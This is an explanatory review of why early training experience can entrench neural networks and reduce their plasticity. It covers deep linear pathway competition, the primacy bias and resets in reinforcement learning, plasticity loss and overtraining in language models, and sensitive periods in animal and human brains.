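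Depth preserves the stronger pathway's head start because the error signal reaching each weight is multiplied by the other weights in its pathway. A one-layer pathway has no other weights to reduce the signal. In a two-layer pathway with a strength of 0.01, both weights are 0.1, so each receives a tenth of the error signal. The weights in the stronger pathway are about 0.71, so each receives about 71% of it. The stronger pathway therefore removes the error before the weak one can grow.

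The timing of the deficit matters for the same reason. In a simulation with four layers per pathway, blocking one pathway for the first 150 epochs left the other to learn every feature. A block of the same length in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and a late block had no noticeable effect.

Another simulation shows that the losing pathway could still learn. Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for 200 epochs and permanently removed a single feature from the other. Once the block ended, the first pathway learned that feature and no others. Its failure to learn the other features therefore reflects entrenchment, not a general loss of plasticity. They modelled the simulation on a 1972 experiment in which damage to part of the open eye's retina allowed the deprived eye to take over the corresponding part of the visual field.

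### What the equations leave out

In all three rows of the table, the final strengths add up to 1, so the network performs the task perfectly. The deficit has changed only which pathway the network relies on. These equations can explain why units come to ignore one input, but not why a network that started on blurred images makes more mistakes.

To study mistakes, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion in the same paper, where a network is given some entries of a table and predicts the rest. They trained networks on a table built from ten underlying patterns, then on one built from five. Long training on the first table made two- and three-layer networks worse at filling in the second, while one-layer networks were equally poor either way. The harm appeared when the networks were given 2,000 of the 10,000 entries, but not 3,000 or more. With enough entries, only the correct completion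 fits the data, but with few entries, many completions fit, and early learning influences which one the network reaches.

Real networks also have nonlinear layers and overlapping features. Kleinman and colleagues found similar competition in small nonlinear networks. However, they argue that a deep linear network eventually reaches the best overall solution, whereas an ordinary network may keep a poor early arrangement permanently. Applying the account to blur also requires assuming that coarse features, which the network learns first, compete with fine ones that could help identify the same objects, because blurring images does not disable one of two separate pathways.

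### Why would a higher learning rate help?

Pawlak found that restoring the original learning rate after the blur almost closes the gap, which any explanation also has to account for. The equations above predict no such recovery, because in continuous training a higher learning rate makes both pathways grow faster without changing their final strengths.

Real training proceeds in separate steps, and large steps can overshoot. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that this can reverse the outcome of the competition. They calculate the sharpness of a solution, its curvature in the steepest direction. For two pathways of equal depth,

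sharpness = D · (*a*₁^(2−2/D) + *a*₂^(2−2/D))

Gradient descent can settle on a solution only if the learning rate is below 2 ÷ sharpness. With three layers and *s* = 1, the sharpness is 3 when one pathway has all the strength and about 2.4 when the pathways share it equally, so the highest stable learning rates are about 0.67 and 0.84. At a rate of 0.75, the network cannot remain in the one-sided solution because it repeatedly overshoots. Kim and Lee prove that, under their assumptions, these oscillations move strength to the weaker pathway until the solution is flat enough to be stable.

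A rate just above the lower limit produces partial sharing, and a higher rate produces more. This fits Pawlak's finding that higher restart rates gave better recovery, although too high a rate can destroy what the stronger pathway has learned. The mechanism requires more than two layers, because with exactly two the sharpness is 2 however the pathways divide the work, so large steps do not favour sharing. Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in small nonlinear networks, but these started with slightly unequal pathways and had no deficit.

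The Fisher information account leads to a similar explanation. Networks harmed by blur keep a higher Fisher information trace, which suggests that they settled in a more sharply curved region of the loss landscape, and a high learning rate makes such regions harder to stay in. Pawlak likewise suggests that a low rate traps the network in a narrow part of the landscape. The match is only approximate, because the trace adds up curvature in all directions, while stability depends on the direction with the most curvature.

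Neither account explains why restarting the learning rate removes the whole gap after training on too few images but not after blur. Pawlak measured accuracy but not Fisher information or the use of individual features, so it is unknown whether the recovered networks rebuilt their middle layers or found another way to classify the images.

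## Why do reinforcement learning agents get stuck on their first experiences?

The image networks in the earlier experiments received good data after the deficit, whatever they had learned before. A reinforcement learning agent may not, because its own actions determine what data it gets. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that these agents can overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. They call this the primacy bias. A bad start can make an agent worse at learning from good data and also keep it from collecting that data.

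### How an agent learns from stored experience

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. A simulated robot might observe the angles of its joints, apply forces to them, and earn more reward the faster it runs. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

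Many agents also train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from an action. Its training target is partly its own estimate:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next action in the next state

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent can learn at every step without waiting for the final outcome, but an error in one estimate can spread to others.

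The agent stores each step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The replay ratio is the number of weight updates per step in the environment. According to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025), ratios of 4 or more are now common in the best agents, because reusing old data reduces the need to collect new data.

This arrangement favours early experience. Suppose an agent keeps everything, samples evenly, and makes *R* updates per step with *B* stored steps in each. By step *T*, it will have trained on the experience from step *i* about

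*R* × *B* × ln(*T* / *i*)

times. In a run of a million steps, the logarithm is 6.9 for step 1,000 and 0.7 for step 500,000, so the agent uses the earlier experience ten times as often. A higher replay ratio leaves that proportion unchanged, but it means many more updates while the buffer is still nearly empty.

### Heavy priming and the data swap

To test an extreme case, Nikishin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling movement. An ordinary agent made one update per step. A "heavily primed" agent collected 100 steps of experience, trained on them 100,000 times, and then continued like the ordinary one. It still had not recovered after almost a million new steps. Weight decay made practically no difference at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

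This training setup is unrealistic, but on the same task, nine updates per step were enough to make an agent perform poorly. To find out whether the problem was the agent's data or its learning, Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a new agent, which quickly reached near-optimal performance. The original agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from it.

However, the swap changed more than the weights. The fresh agent had a large and varied buffer from its first update, while the failing agent had made its early updates on very little data. The fresh agent also collected its own data afterward. The result fits the idea that the order in which the data arrived caused the harm, since much the same data did no harm when they were available all at once.

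### Why resets work, and why they need the buffer

As a remedy, the researchers proposed resetting some or all of the network's layers to random starting values at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They reset SAC's small networks completely every 200,000 steps. In SPR, an agent that learns Atari games from limited play, they reset only the final layer, every 20,000 steps. In DrQ, which learns to control movement from images, they reset the last three of seven layers.

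On 26 Atari games, resets raised SPR's score from 0.380 to 0.478, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. On movement tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, resets raised SAC's score from 501 to 656 and DrQ's from 569 to 762. All of these scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results to limit the influence of exceptional runs, and they come from the best settings found with and without resets.

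The benefit depended heavily on the replay ratio, as SAC's scores show:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets did not help and may have hurt, though the margins of error overlap. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled the score. Without resets, the agent got steadily worse the more it trained on the same data.

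Agents usually regained their previous performance within a few thousand steps of a reset, because the buffer still held everything they had experienced. When the researchers also emptied the buffer at each reset, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch. Emptying the buffer also recreates the original problem, since the new weights are again first updated on a handful of experiences. Resets worked equally well when they restored the layers' initial random weights, so those weights had not caused the problem.

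Resetting an agent's weights removes what it learned from its experience, but the experience stays in the replay buffer. A reset would therefore be a poor remedy if the stored rewards had encouraged the wrong behaviour, because the agent would learn from the same rewards again.

### Is overfitting really the cause?

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the priming experiment on an easier task, spinning an object with a simulated finger. They collected 1,000 steps and trained on them 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 times. More priming delayed learning, and some agents got stuck, but learning was still possible.

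They argue that the main problem is runaway value estimates. In their tasks, each reward is at most 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so an action's true value cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. During priming, the critic's estimates grew to extreme values even for the experiences it was training on. Ordinary overfitting would have produced accurate values for those experiences and poor ones for new situations.

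The likely cause is that the target includes the value of the *next* action, which the agent may never have tried. If the critic overrates that action, nothing in the buffer corrects it, and the error enters the next target. When Hussing and colleagues kept the policy close to actions already in the buffer, the estimates diverged much less. They then added a step that divides the critic's internal features by their overall length, so that the features cannot grow:

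new features = features ÷ length of the feature vector

With this change, even a heavily primed agent started learning immediately. In ordinary training, an agent with the change performed about as well at 8 updates per step as a standard agent with resets did at 32. Resets still helped somewhat at 32, so divergence is only part of the explanation.

Hussing and colleagues also found that value estimates could diverge at any point in training, which suggests that part of what looks like a primacy bias is not specific to early experience. But *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents lose plasticity most in the very early stages, especially when their observations are noisy. It also finds that unstable value estimates are catastrophic, whereas lost plasticity and overfitting to early samples usually cause only gradual declines.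 The complete collapse after heavy priming is therefore probably due largely to instability, with early experience having a milder effect.

Resets can fix both problems even when neither has been identified, so they are useful in practice but poor evidence about the cause. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) finds that resets can also destroy useful features, and that some plasticity returns without them as new data arrive. Gentler methods may be enough. In *FIRE* (2026), a reinitialisation designed to preserve more of what the network had learned matched or outperformed full resets. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes an agent that makes five updates per step without resets by controlling the scale of its layers and weights.

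### When a poor learner collects poor data

An agent that acts badly sees little of what a better agent would see. A robot that always falls over, for example, collects hardly any data about running. This can trap an agent even if its network can still learn. On difficult tasks with a simulated dog, Hussing and colleagues found that SAC with resets did no better than random movement. They suggest that a reset helps only if the agent has already earned some reward, since otherwise the buffer contains little worth relearning.

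The two causes can reinforce each other. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that explores a maze by seeking out places it is uncertain about. As its network lost plasticity, the policy stopped adapting to new discoveries and exploration stalled. Partially resetting the network allowed exploration to continue.

People can fall into a similar trap. Someone who attends one dull lecture in a good series may never go back, and so never find out that the others are better. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. It is an example of a learning trap, which *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience.

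*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports an earlier experiment in which 101 people played a beekeeper. Sixteen varieties of cartoon bee differed in four features, such as number of legs and body pattern. The four varieties with a particular combination of two features were dangerous, and the rest were friendly. On each of 64 trials, participants chose whether to harvest honey from a hive. Harvesting earned them 2 cents if the bees were friendly and cost them 10 cents if the bees were dangerous. Avoiding the hive earned nothing.

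One group learned what was in a hive only if they harvested from it, while the other group also learned what was in the hives they skipped. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second group 81.5%. Participants in the first group more often behaved as if a single feature marked dangerous bees, so they avoided some friendly ones and never discovered the mistake.

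Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a computer model of learning. The model fell into the trap when its own choices determined its feedback, but not when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen trials. The trap therefore depends on *which* evidence is missing. In the data-swap experiment, by contrast, the agent had adequate evidence and failed to use it. A new learner would not do much better than the beekeepers unless it also tried the hives they had avoided.

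Younger learners don't necessarily get stuck on their first experiences more easily. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in such a task and learned its true structure better. Adults were more inclined to avoid losses, which left them with less information.

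### Does this happen in language models?

Few researchers have tested this directly, and their experiments mostly concern mathematics and coding, not values. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to heavy priming in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. One version trained 200 times on a single small batch before continuing with the rest of the data, and its performance in mathematics did not recover. This shows only that one ordinary pass through the remaining data was not enough. Preference optimisation on a fixed batch also lacks the loop in which an agent's actions determine its next data.

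Liu and colleagues also tested partial resets, which move selected weights back towards the model's starting point:

new weights = α × current weights + (1 − α) × initial weights

With α = 0.5, the model solved 43.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, a small gain over the 41.7% it solved with no reset (α = 1). It solved 38.3% when the selected weights were fully restored to their initial values (α = 0). These initial weights come from the already trained model and are not random, so this kind of reset can undo recent training but not anything the model learned in pretraining.

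*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) applies a similar remedy to models that have had too much fine-tuning on example answers. Reinforcement learning on these models produces large gradients but little improvement, so the paper proposes blending the model with its earlier version and resetting selected units. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses "reset" in a narrower sense. When long training stalled, the researchers kept the model's weights but cleared the optimiser's memory and replaced the reference model, an earlier copy that training penalises the model for departing from.

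Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat pretraining as the early experience in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They first trained small networks on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then rewarded the networks for correct answers. The more uneven the mix of digits in the first stage, the longer the networks took to learn the rare ones.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It improved on problems it could already often solve, but gained little on hard ones, even when it trained only on those. With longer training on hard problems, it solved more of the ones the original model had never solved, but forgot how to solve easier ones.

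Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress to the model's reliance on pretrained features. In the published models they analysed, reinforcement learning changed these features much less than fine-tuning on example answers did, although those models also differed in their data and training. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. A model that rarely produces a correct answer rarely earns a reward, so, like the beekeepers who avoided the friendly hives, it has little to learn from.

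## Do neural networks lose the ability to learn as training goes on?

Under some conditions, training reduces a neural network's ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. A network that learns thousands of tasks in a row can end up learning new ones no better than a far simpler network, and small language models eventually become slower at picking up a new language. Long pretraining also makes a language model's existing abilities easier to destroy, which may matter more in practice than loss of plasticity.

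### Lost plasticity, entrenchment and forgetting

Suppose a network learns to classify animals and then trains on vehicles. If it has lost plasticity, it will learn vehicles less well than a newly initialized network would, even if the two tasks have little in common. Entrenchment is narrower: an entrenched network might learn vehicles normally but still identify animals by the background of the picture, because its later learning built on that habit. Catastrophic forgetting is the opposite failure, in which learning about vehicles erases what the network knew about animals.

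Testing the network on vehicles can reveal lost plasticity, while forgetting can show up when it is tested on animals again. Telling the two apart matters because making the weights easier to change helps a network that has lost plasticity but makes forgetting worse. To tell lost plasticity from entrenchment, an experimenter has to test whether the network also struggles to learn new material unrelated to its early training.

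### Two thousand tasks in a row

Psychologists reported loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, were the first to demonstrate it systematically in modern networks. They made a long sequence of tasks by pairing 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet, so that a network might learn to tell cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 images, and the researchers tested it on 200 new ones. The tasks do not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy means the network is learning less well.

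The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen substantially at every learning rate. Some did only slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and others did worse. At some learning rates, accuracy rose for a while before it fell, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that training on earlier tasks was helping.

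In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on five classes from CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time until it had all 100. They kept the old classes in the training data, so forgetting doesn't explain the results. At each stage, they compared the network with a fresh one trained on the same classes. The earlier training improved accuracy until there were about 40 classes, then reduced it by a growing amount. With all 100 classes, the older network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

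A falling learning rate cannot explain this result, because the researchers reset it to 0.1 at the start of every stage. Pawlak found that resetting the learning rate removed the harm from a single stage of training on too few images, but here the harm accumulated over 20 stages and 4,000 epochs. Entrenchment is also unlikely to explain it. If the network had kept relying on features that suited the early classes, it should have recognised those classes better than the later ones, but accuracy did not depend on when a class was added.

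Networks can lose the ability to learn even when the task stays the same. When a simulated ant learned to walk on a floor with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing every episode. However, a reinforcement learning agent's data change whenever its behaviour does, so this is weaker evidence than the image experiments.

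### Replacing the least-used units

Dohare and colleagues reasoned that the only difference between a network at its first task and at its last is its weights. The random starting weights must therefore have some property that helps learning and that training gradually destroys. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding small amounts of fresh randomness. (Backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating gradients.) It keeps a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer:

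new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |unit's output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer gives it little weight. At intervals, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not disturb what the network already does. Since this also gives the unit a score of zero, the algorithm does not replace it again for a fixed number of updates (1,000 in the CIFAR-100 experiment).

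With 512 units in a layer and a replacement rate of 0.00001 per update, the algorithm replaces only about one unit every 200 updates. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100, and the algorithm also worked best on the ImageNet pairs. Two simpler methods also maintained plasticity on the ImageNet pairs. One penalises large weights, and the other, from Ash and Adams, shrinks and perturbs the weights.

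Continual backpropagation has not always worked. In *FIRE*, it performed poorly when image networks received their training data in stages. *FIRE* proposes that replacing units preserves a network's ability to fit new training examples but does less for its accuracy on unseen ones. This cannot be the full explanation, because Dohare and colleagues also measured accuracy on unseen images.

### What changes inside the network?

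To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 800 tasks made from handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They saw three changes in the network as its learning got worse.

More units became inactive as training went on. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If that happens for every example, no gradient reaches the unit's incoming weights, so it stops learning and is called dead. At one learning rate, up to 25% of the units were dead by the end. With Adam, the optimiser whose variants are standard for language models, about 60% were dead and learning deteriorated much further. However, dropout made the loss of plasticity worse without increasing the number of dead units.

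The weights also grew. As Lyle and colleagues argued, larger weights make the same learning rate less effective. They can also make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, so that no single learning rate suits every direction. In the digit tasks, penalising large weights stopped the growth and reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it, and units continued to die. In the walking ant task, the penalty made the weights so small that the agent could not settle on good behaviour.

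The third change was a collapse in effective rank, which measures how many independent patterns a layer's units can produce between them. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the layer's total strength that belong to each independent pattern, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, and most of the units are redundant. Such a network has little variety to draw on when learning a new task. But low rank can't be sufficient to cause the loss of plasticity, because shrinking and perturbing the weights produced a lower effective rank than ordinary training yet almost completely prevented that loss.

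Other researchers blame sharp curvature, which requires a low learning rate and so slows learning in flatter directions. *FIRE* connects curvature with the other suspects through a single measure of a layer's weight matrix *W*:

deviation = ‖*W*ᵀ*W* − *I*‖²

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the deviation is zero when the layer stretches all input patterns equally. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a small deviation limits curvature, keeps units similarly active and prevents rank from collapsing. In practice, reducing the deviation restored plasticity and flattened the loss on upcoming data. But because reducing it changes all of these properties together, it is unclear which of them restored plasticity.

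### Testing language models on Vietnamese

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same decline in transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained the models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of each, and repeated this sequence for up to 48 cycles.

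At the end of each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They discarded the copy afterwards, so the main model never learned any Vietnamese. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and cleared the optimiser's memory before each language, which rules out two other explanations for slow learning.

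Practice with other languages helped at first, especially in larger models, but every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-weight model after the seventh. The effects were small. At its best, the 314-million-weight model had improved its average loss over the whole Vietnamese test by a little over 1.5%. The researchers compared each model with itself after one cycle, not with an untrained model, so the decline does not show that starting again would have been better.

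The researchers fitted a formula to the point at which decline began:

number of 5-billion-token blocks before decline = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.83

Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size increases the number of training tokens before the decline by only about 77%. When extrapolated, the formula predicts decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

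To test whether switching abruptly between languages caused the decline, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained models on a constant mixture of all eight. These models declined too. The 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. This result is the most relevant to ordinary pretraining, which also uses mixed data, but they tried the mixture only on models with 5, 12 and 27 million weights.

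None of the proposed causes explained the decline by itself. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-weight model declined most severely with no increase in inactive units after its fifth cycle. In the 106-million-weight model, the weights shrank during part of the decline. Some attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use, came to spread their attention almost evenly, and others came to focus on very few words. Neither change consistently accompanied the decline.

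### Why a full reset is a poor remedy for language models

Full resets work well in reinforcement learning, where an agent can quickly relearn from its stored experience, but fully resetting a language model would erase much more learning.

*FIRE* describes a test on a language model with about 100 million weights, trained first on Wikipedia articles and then on a mixture of those articles and web pages. Starting the second stage from random weights gave worse results than continuing from the trained weights, even though the continued model had lost some plasticity. This gap shrank as the first stage got longer, because the continued model did worse.

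The method that gives the paper its name keeps more of what the model knows. Before the new data arrive, it replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one whose deviation is zero:

new *W* = *W*(*W*ᵀ*W*)^(−1/2)

This preserves the patterns the layer responds to but makes their strengths equal. A fast approximation adds less than 1% to training time. The language model treated this way did better than those that continued unchanged, started from scratch or had their weights shrunk and perturbed, even after the longest first stage. The old data were still available in these tests, which helps the model recover anything the change disrupts.

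### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can improve a language model yet make it worse after fine-tuning, which they call catastrophic overtraining. Their main example is OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights whose developers published copies from different points in its training. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

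Before fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining performed steadily better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it did no better than a copy with half as much pretraining. It was worse at the task it had just been fine-tuned on and had also lost more of its general ability.

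These losses do not always occur together. When the researchers trained the same copies to answer questions about images, those with more pretraining still did better on the new task but lost more of their ability to answer ordinary text questions. A model that had simply become rigid would learn little and forget little.

Springer and colleagues then pretrained smaller models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. This is the clearest evidence of fragility, because adding noise involves no learning. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models with longer pretraining. When they chose the best learning rate for each model and task, very long pretraining harmed performance on the new task in two of six cases and general text prediction in four.

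Fragility can itself cause poor adaptation. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a standard approximation for small changes to the weights:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

If the curvature doubles, the weights can move only about 71% as far for the same amount of forgetting. A lower learning rate will keep them within that distance, but the model may then not learn the new task properly. The developer of an overtrained model therefore has to accept either more forgetting or less learning.

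### Why does longer pretraining make a model fragile?

Springer and colleagues offer an explanation based on two-layer linear networks, which learn strong patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength *s* reduces the loss by *s*², but it also increases the damage from later noise by at least *c* × *s*, where *c* depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. Suppose *c* is 0.1. Learning a pattern of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25, and noise adds back only about 0.05. Learning a pattern of strength 0.05 lowers the loss by only 0.0025, and noise adds back at least 0.005, so a network that will later be disturbed ends up with a lower loss if it doesn't learn that pattern.

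Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the problem to the falling learning rate. Lowering the rate lets the model settle in more sharply curved regions of the loss surface. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, estimated sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant. Once the rate began to fall, estimated sharpness rose steeply and fine-tuning caused much more forgetting.

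Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as more likely both to learn new features and to forget old ones, which is the opposite of lost plasticity. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate is probably not the only cause of fragility, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, and those with longer pretraining were still more fragile.

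Experiments that change the curvature give stronger evidence that it matters. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which calculates each update after moving the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. In a model with 60 million weights, it reduced forgetting by 80% after fine-tuning on computer code. Using it only during midtraining of a later OLMo model with 1 billion weights reduced forgetting by 31% after mathematical fine-tuning. Higher learning rates in pretraining and a shorter final decline in the learning rate also reduced forgetting, even when they made the original model slightly worse.

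Stronger weight decay can improve adaptation too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. In a 1-billion-weight model with long pretraining, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the best text prediction before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Since the model trained with 0.3 started out worse, its advantage must have come from the fine-tuning itself.

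### How far do these results extend?

Leading developers generally do not disclose the size of their current models, but Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 had 405 billion weights in 2024, about 1,300 times as many as the largest model in the Vietnamese experiment. Even the evidence on overtraining comes mainly from models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

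Large models may be able to train on more tokens before they lose plasticity. The formula of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predicts that decline would begin after roughly 260 trillion tokens in a model with 405 billion weights, and after about 10 trillion in one with 8 billion. Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion. If the formula held at these sizes, small models with very long pretraining would be most at risk. But these predictions are far outside the range of the eight small models used to fit the formula, and those models used a constant learning rate, unlike most commercial ones.

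The tasks are also very different from the work of a modern assistant. Learning Vietnamese from billions of tokens is closer to further pretraining than to brief post-training, and most of the fine-tuning experiments measured skills such as mathematics, coding and answering questions. The experiment closest to changing a model's values was one of the twelve tasks in Han and colleagues, which trained models to give less harmful answers. Stronger weight decay in pretraining made that training more effective too.

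## Do sensitive periods end because the brain matures or because it has already learned?

An artificial network's structure never changes, so if its early learning is hard to undo, the cause must be the learning itself or the training schedule. In a growing brain, physical change is another possible cause. On the maturational account, a sensitive period ends because chemical and structural changes make the brain's circuits more stable at a certain stage. On the learning account, it ends because the brain has already learned so much that new experience makes less difference. The maturational account predicts that an older beginner who has learned nothing relevant will struggle, while the learning account predicts that they will do about as well as a young beginner.

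### How a sensitive period opens and closes

Researchers know most about the sensitive period in the visual cortex, where Takao Hensch and others have linked its start to inhibitory cells, which quieten their neighbours by releasing a chemical called GABA. According to *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* (2023), the period opens when a fast-firing type of inhibitory cell, the parvalbumin cell, matures. Benzodiazepines, sedatives that strengthen the effect of GABA, can make it open early. In normal young mice, closing one eye shifts the cortex's responses towards the open eye. *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* (2023) reports that mice with a disrupted gene for making GABA did not show this shift until they received benzodiazepines.

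As parvalbumin cells mature, meshes of proteins and sugars called perineuronal nets form around them. The nets hold existing connections in place, and researchers describe them as a brake on plasticity. *CDKL5 deficiency results in atypical subregion-specific expression of perineuronal nets* reports that the nets increase as the sensitive period for vision ends, and that removing them from the adult visual cortex restores plasticity. The removal experiments are stronger evidence that the nets limit plasticity than the increase is, because many other things also change as an animal grows up. However, *Synaptic and Circuit Mechanisms Shaping Neurodevelopmental and Psychiatric Outcomes* describes the restored plasticity as only partial, so the nets are probably not the only thing limiting it.

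The brakes seem to be useful. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin explain that oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage, can prevent the nets from forming properly. Plasticity then stays too high, and the circuit does not consolidate what it has learned.

Knudsen points out that many of the changes that stabilise a circuit could result either from age or from strong, repeated activity in the circuit, so finding such a change does not show which caused it. The balance between age and experience seems to differ between systems. A duckling's bonding period can end soon after it has had the right experience, whereas the barn owl's period for learning its sound map ends gradually with development. In rodents, an early sensitive period for hearing normally ends when the eyes open, and delaying eye-opening prolongs it.

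Neither account alone can explain the effects of deprivation. Kittens raised in darkness and songbirds raised without song stay changeable for longer than usual, which suggests that experience helps to close the period. But the period still ends, which suggests that age does too. Even researchers who emphasise biological brakes usually accept a role for experience. *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch* (Gervain, Vines and colleagues, 2013), which Hensch co-wrote, attributes closure to maturation and experience acting together.

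### Can drugs reopen a sensitive period?

If biological brakes limit learning in adults, releasing them should let adults learn more like the young do. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin describe several attempts to do this. The antidepressant fluoxetine increased plasticity in the visual cortex of adult rodents and of people with amblyopia, poor vision in one eye caused by abnormal early visual experience. Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019) found that the drug MDMA reopened a sensitive period for social reward learning in rodents, and that the effect depended on the hormone oxytocin.

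Of these results, the MDMA result is the closest to a change in values, because it concerns what an animal finds rewarding. But an animal that can form new preferences may still keep its old ones, so reopening the sensitive period does not by itself show that a drug can correct a preference learned early.

Gervain and colleagues tested how valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, affects absolute pitch. Absolute pitch is the ability to name a musical note without hearing a reference note, and people who have it usually began musical training before the age of six. Valproate blocks HDAC, an enzyme that affects how active genes are and acts as another brake on plasticity. In earlier experiments, drugs that block HDAC had enabled adult mice to form sound preferences that they can normally acquire only when young.

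The researchers gave 24 young men either valproate or a placebo for about two weeks. Most had little or no musical training. During the second week, they watched a daily ten-minute video that paired six notes with names such as Sarah and David. They then heard 18 piano tones and chose a name for each. Guessing would give 3 correct answers on average. The valproate group averaged 5.09 and the placebo group 3.50.

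The men then switched treatments and learned six new notes, and this time valproate had no effect. Those taking it averaged 2.75 correct answers, compared with 3.33 for those taking the placebo. Gervain and colleagues suggest that the first set of names interfered with the second. That is plausible, but the positive result then depends on the first stage alone, in which 11 men took valproate and 12 took the placebo. Of the 18 men who completed both stages, 17 correctly guessed in which stage they had taken the drug, mainly because of side effects such as drowsiness and nausea. The researchers did not test the men's ability beforehand or check whether the improvement lasted.

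The improvement was also small. A score of 5.09 out of 18 is 28%, whereas people with absolute pitch typically score between 70% and 99%. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* (2019) notes that performance in the drug study was well below the usual threshold for absolute pitch.

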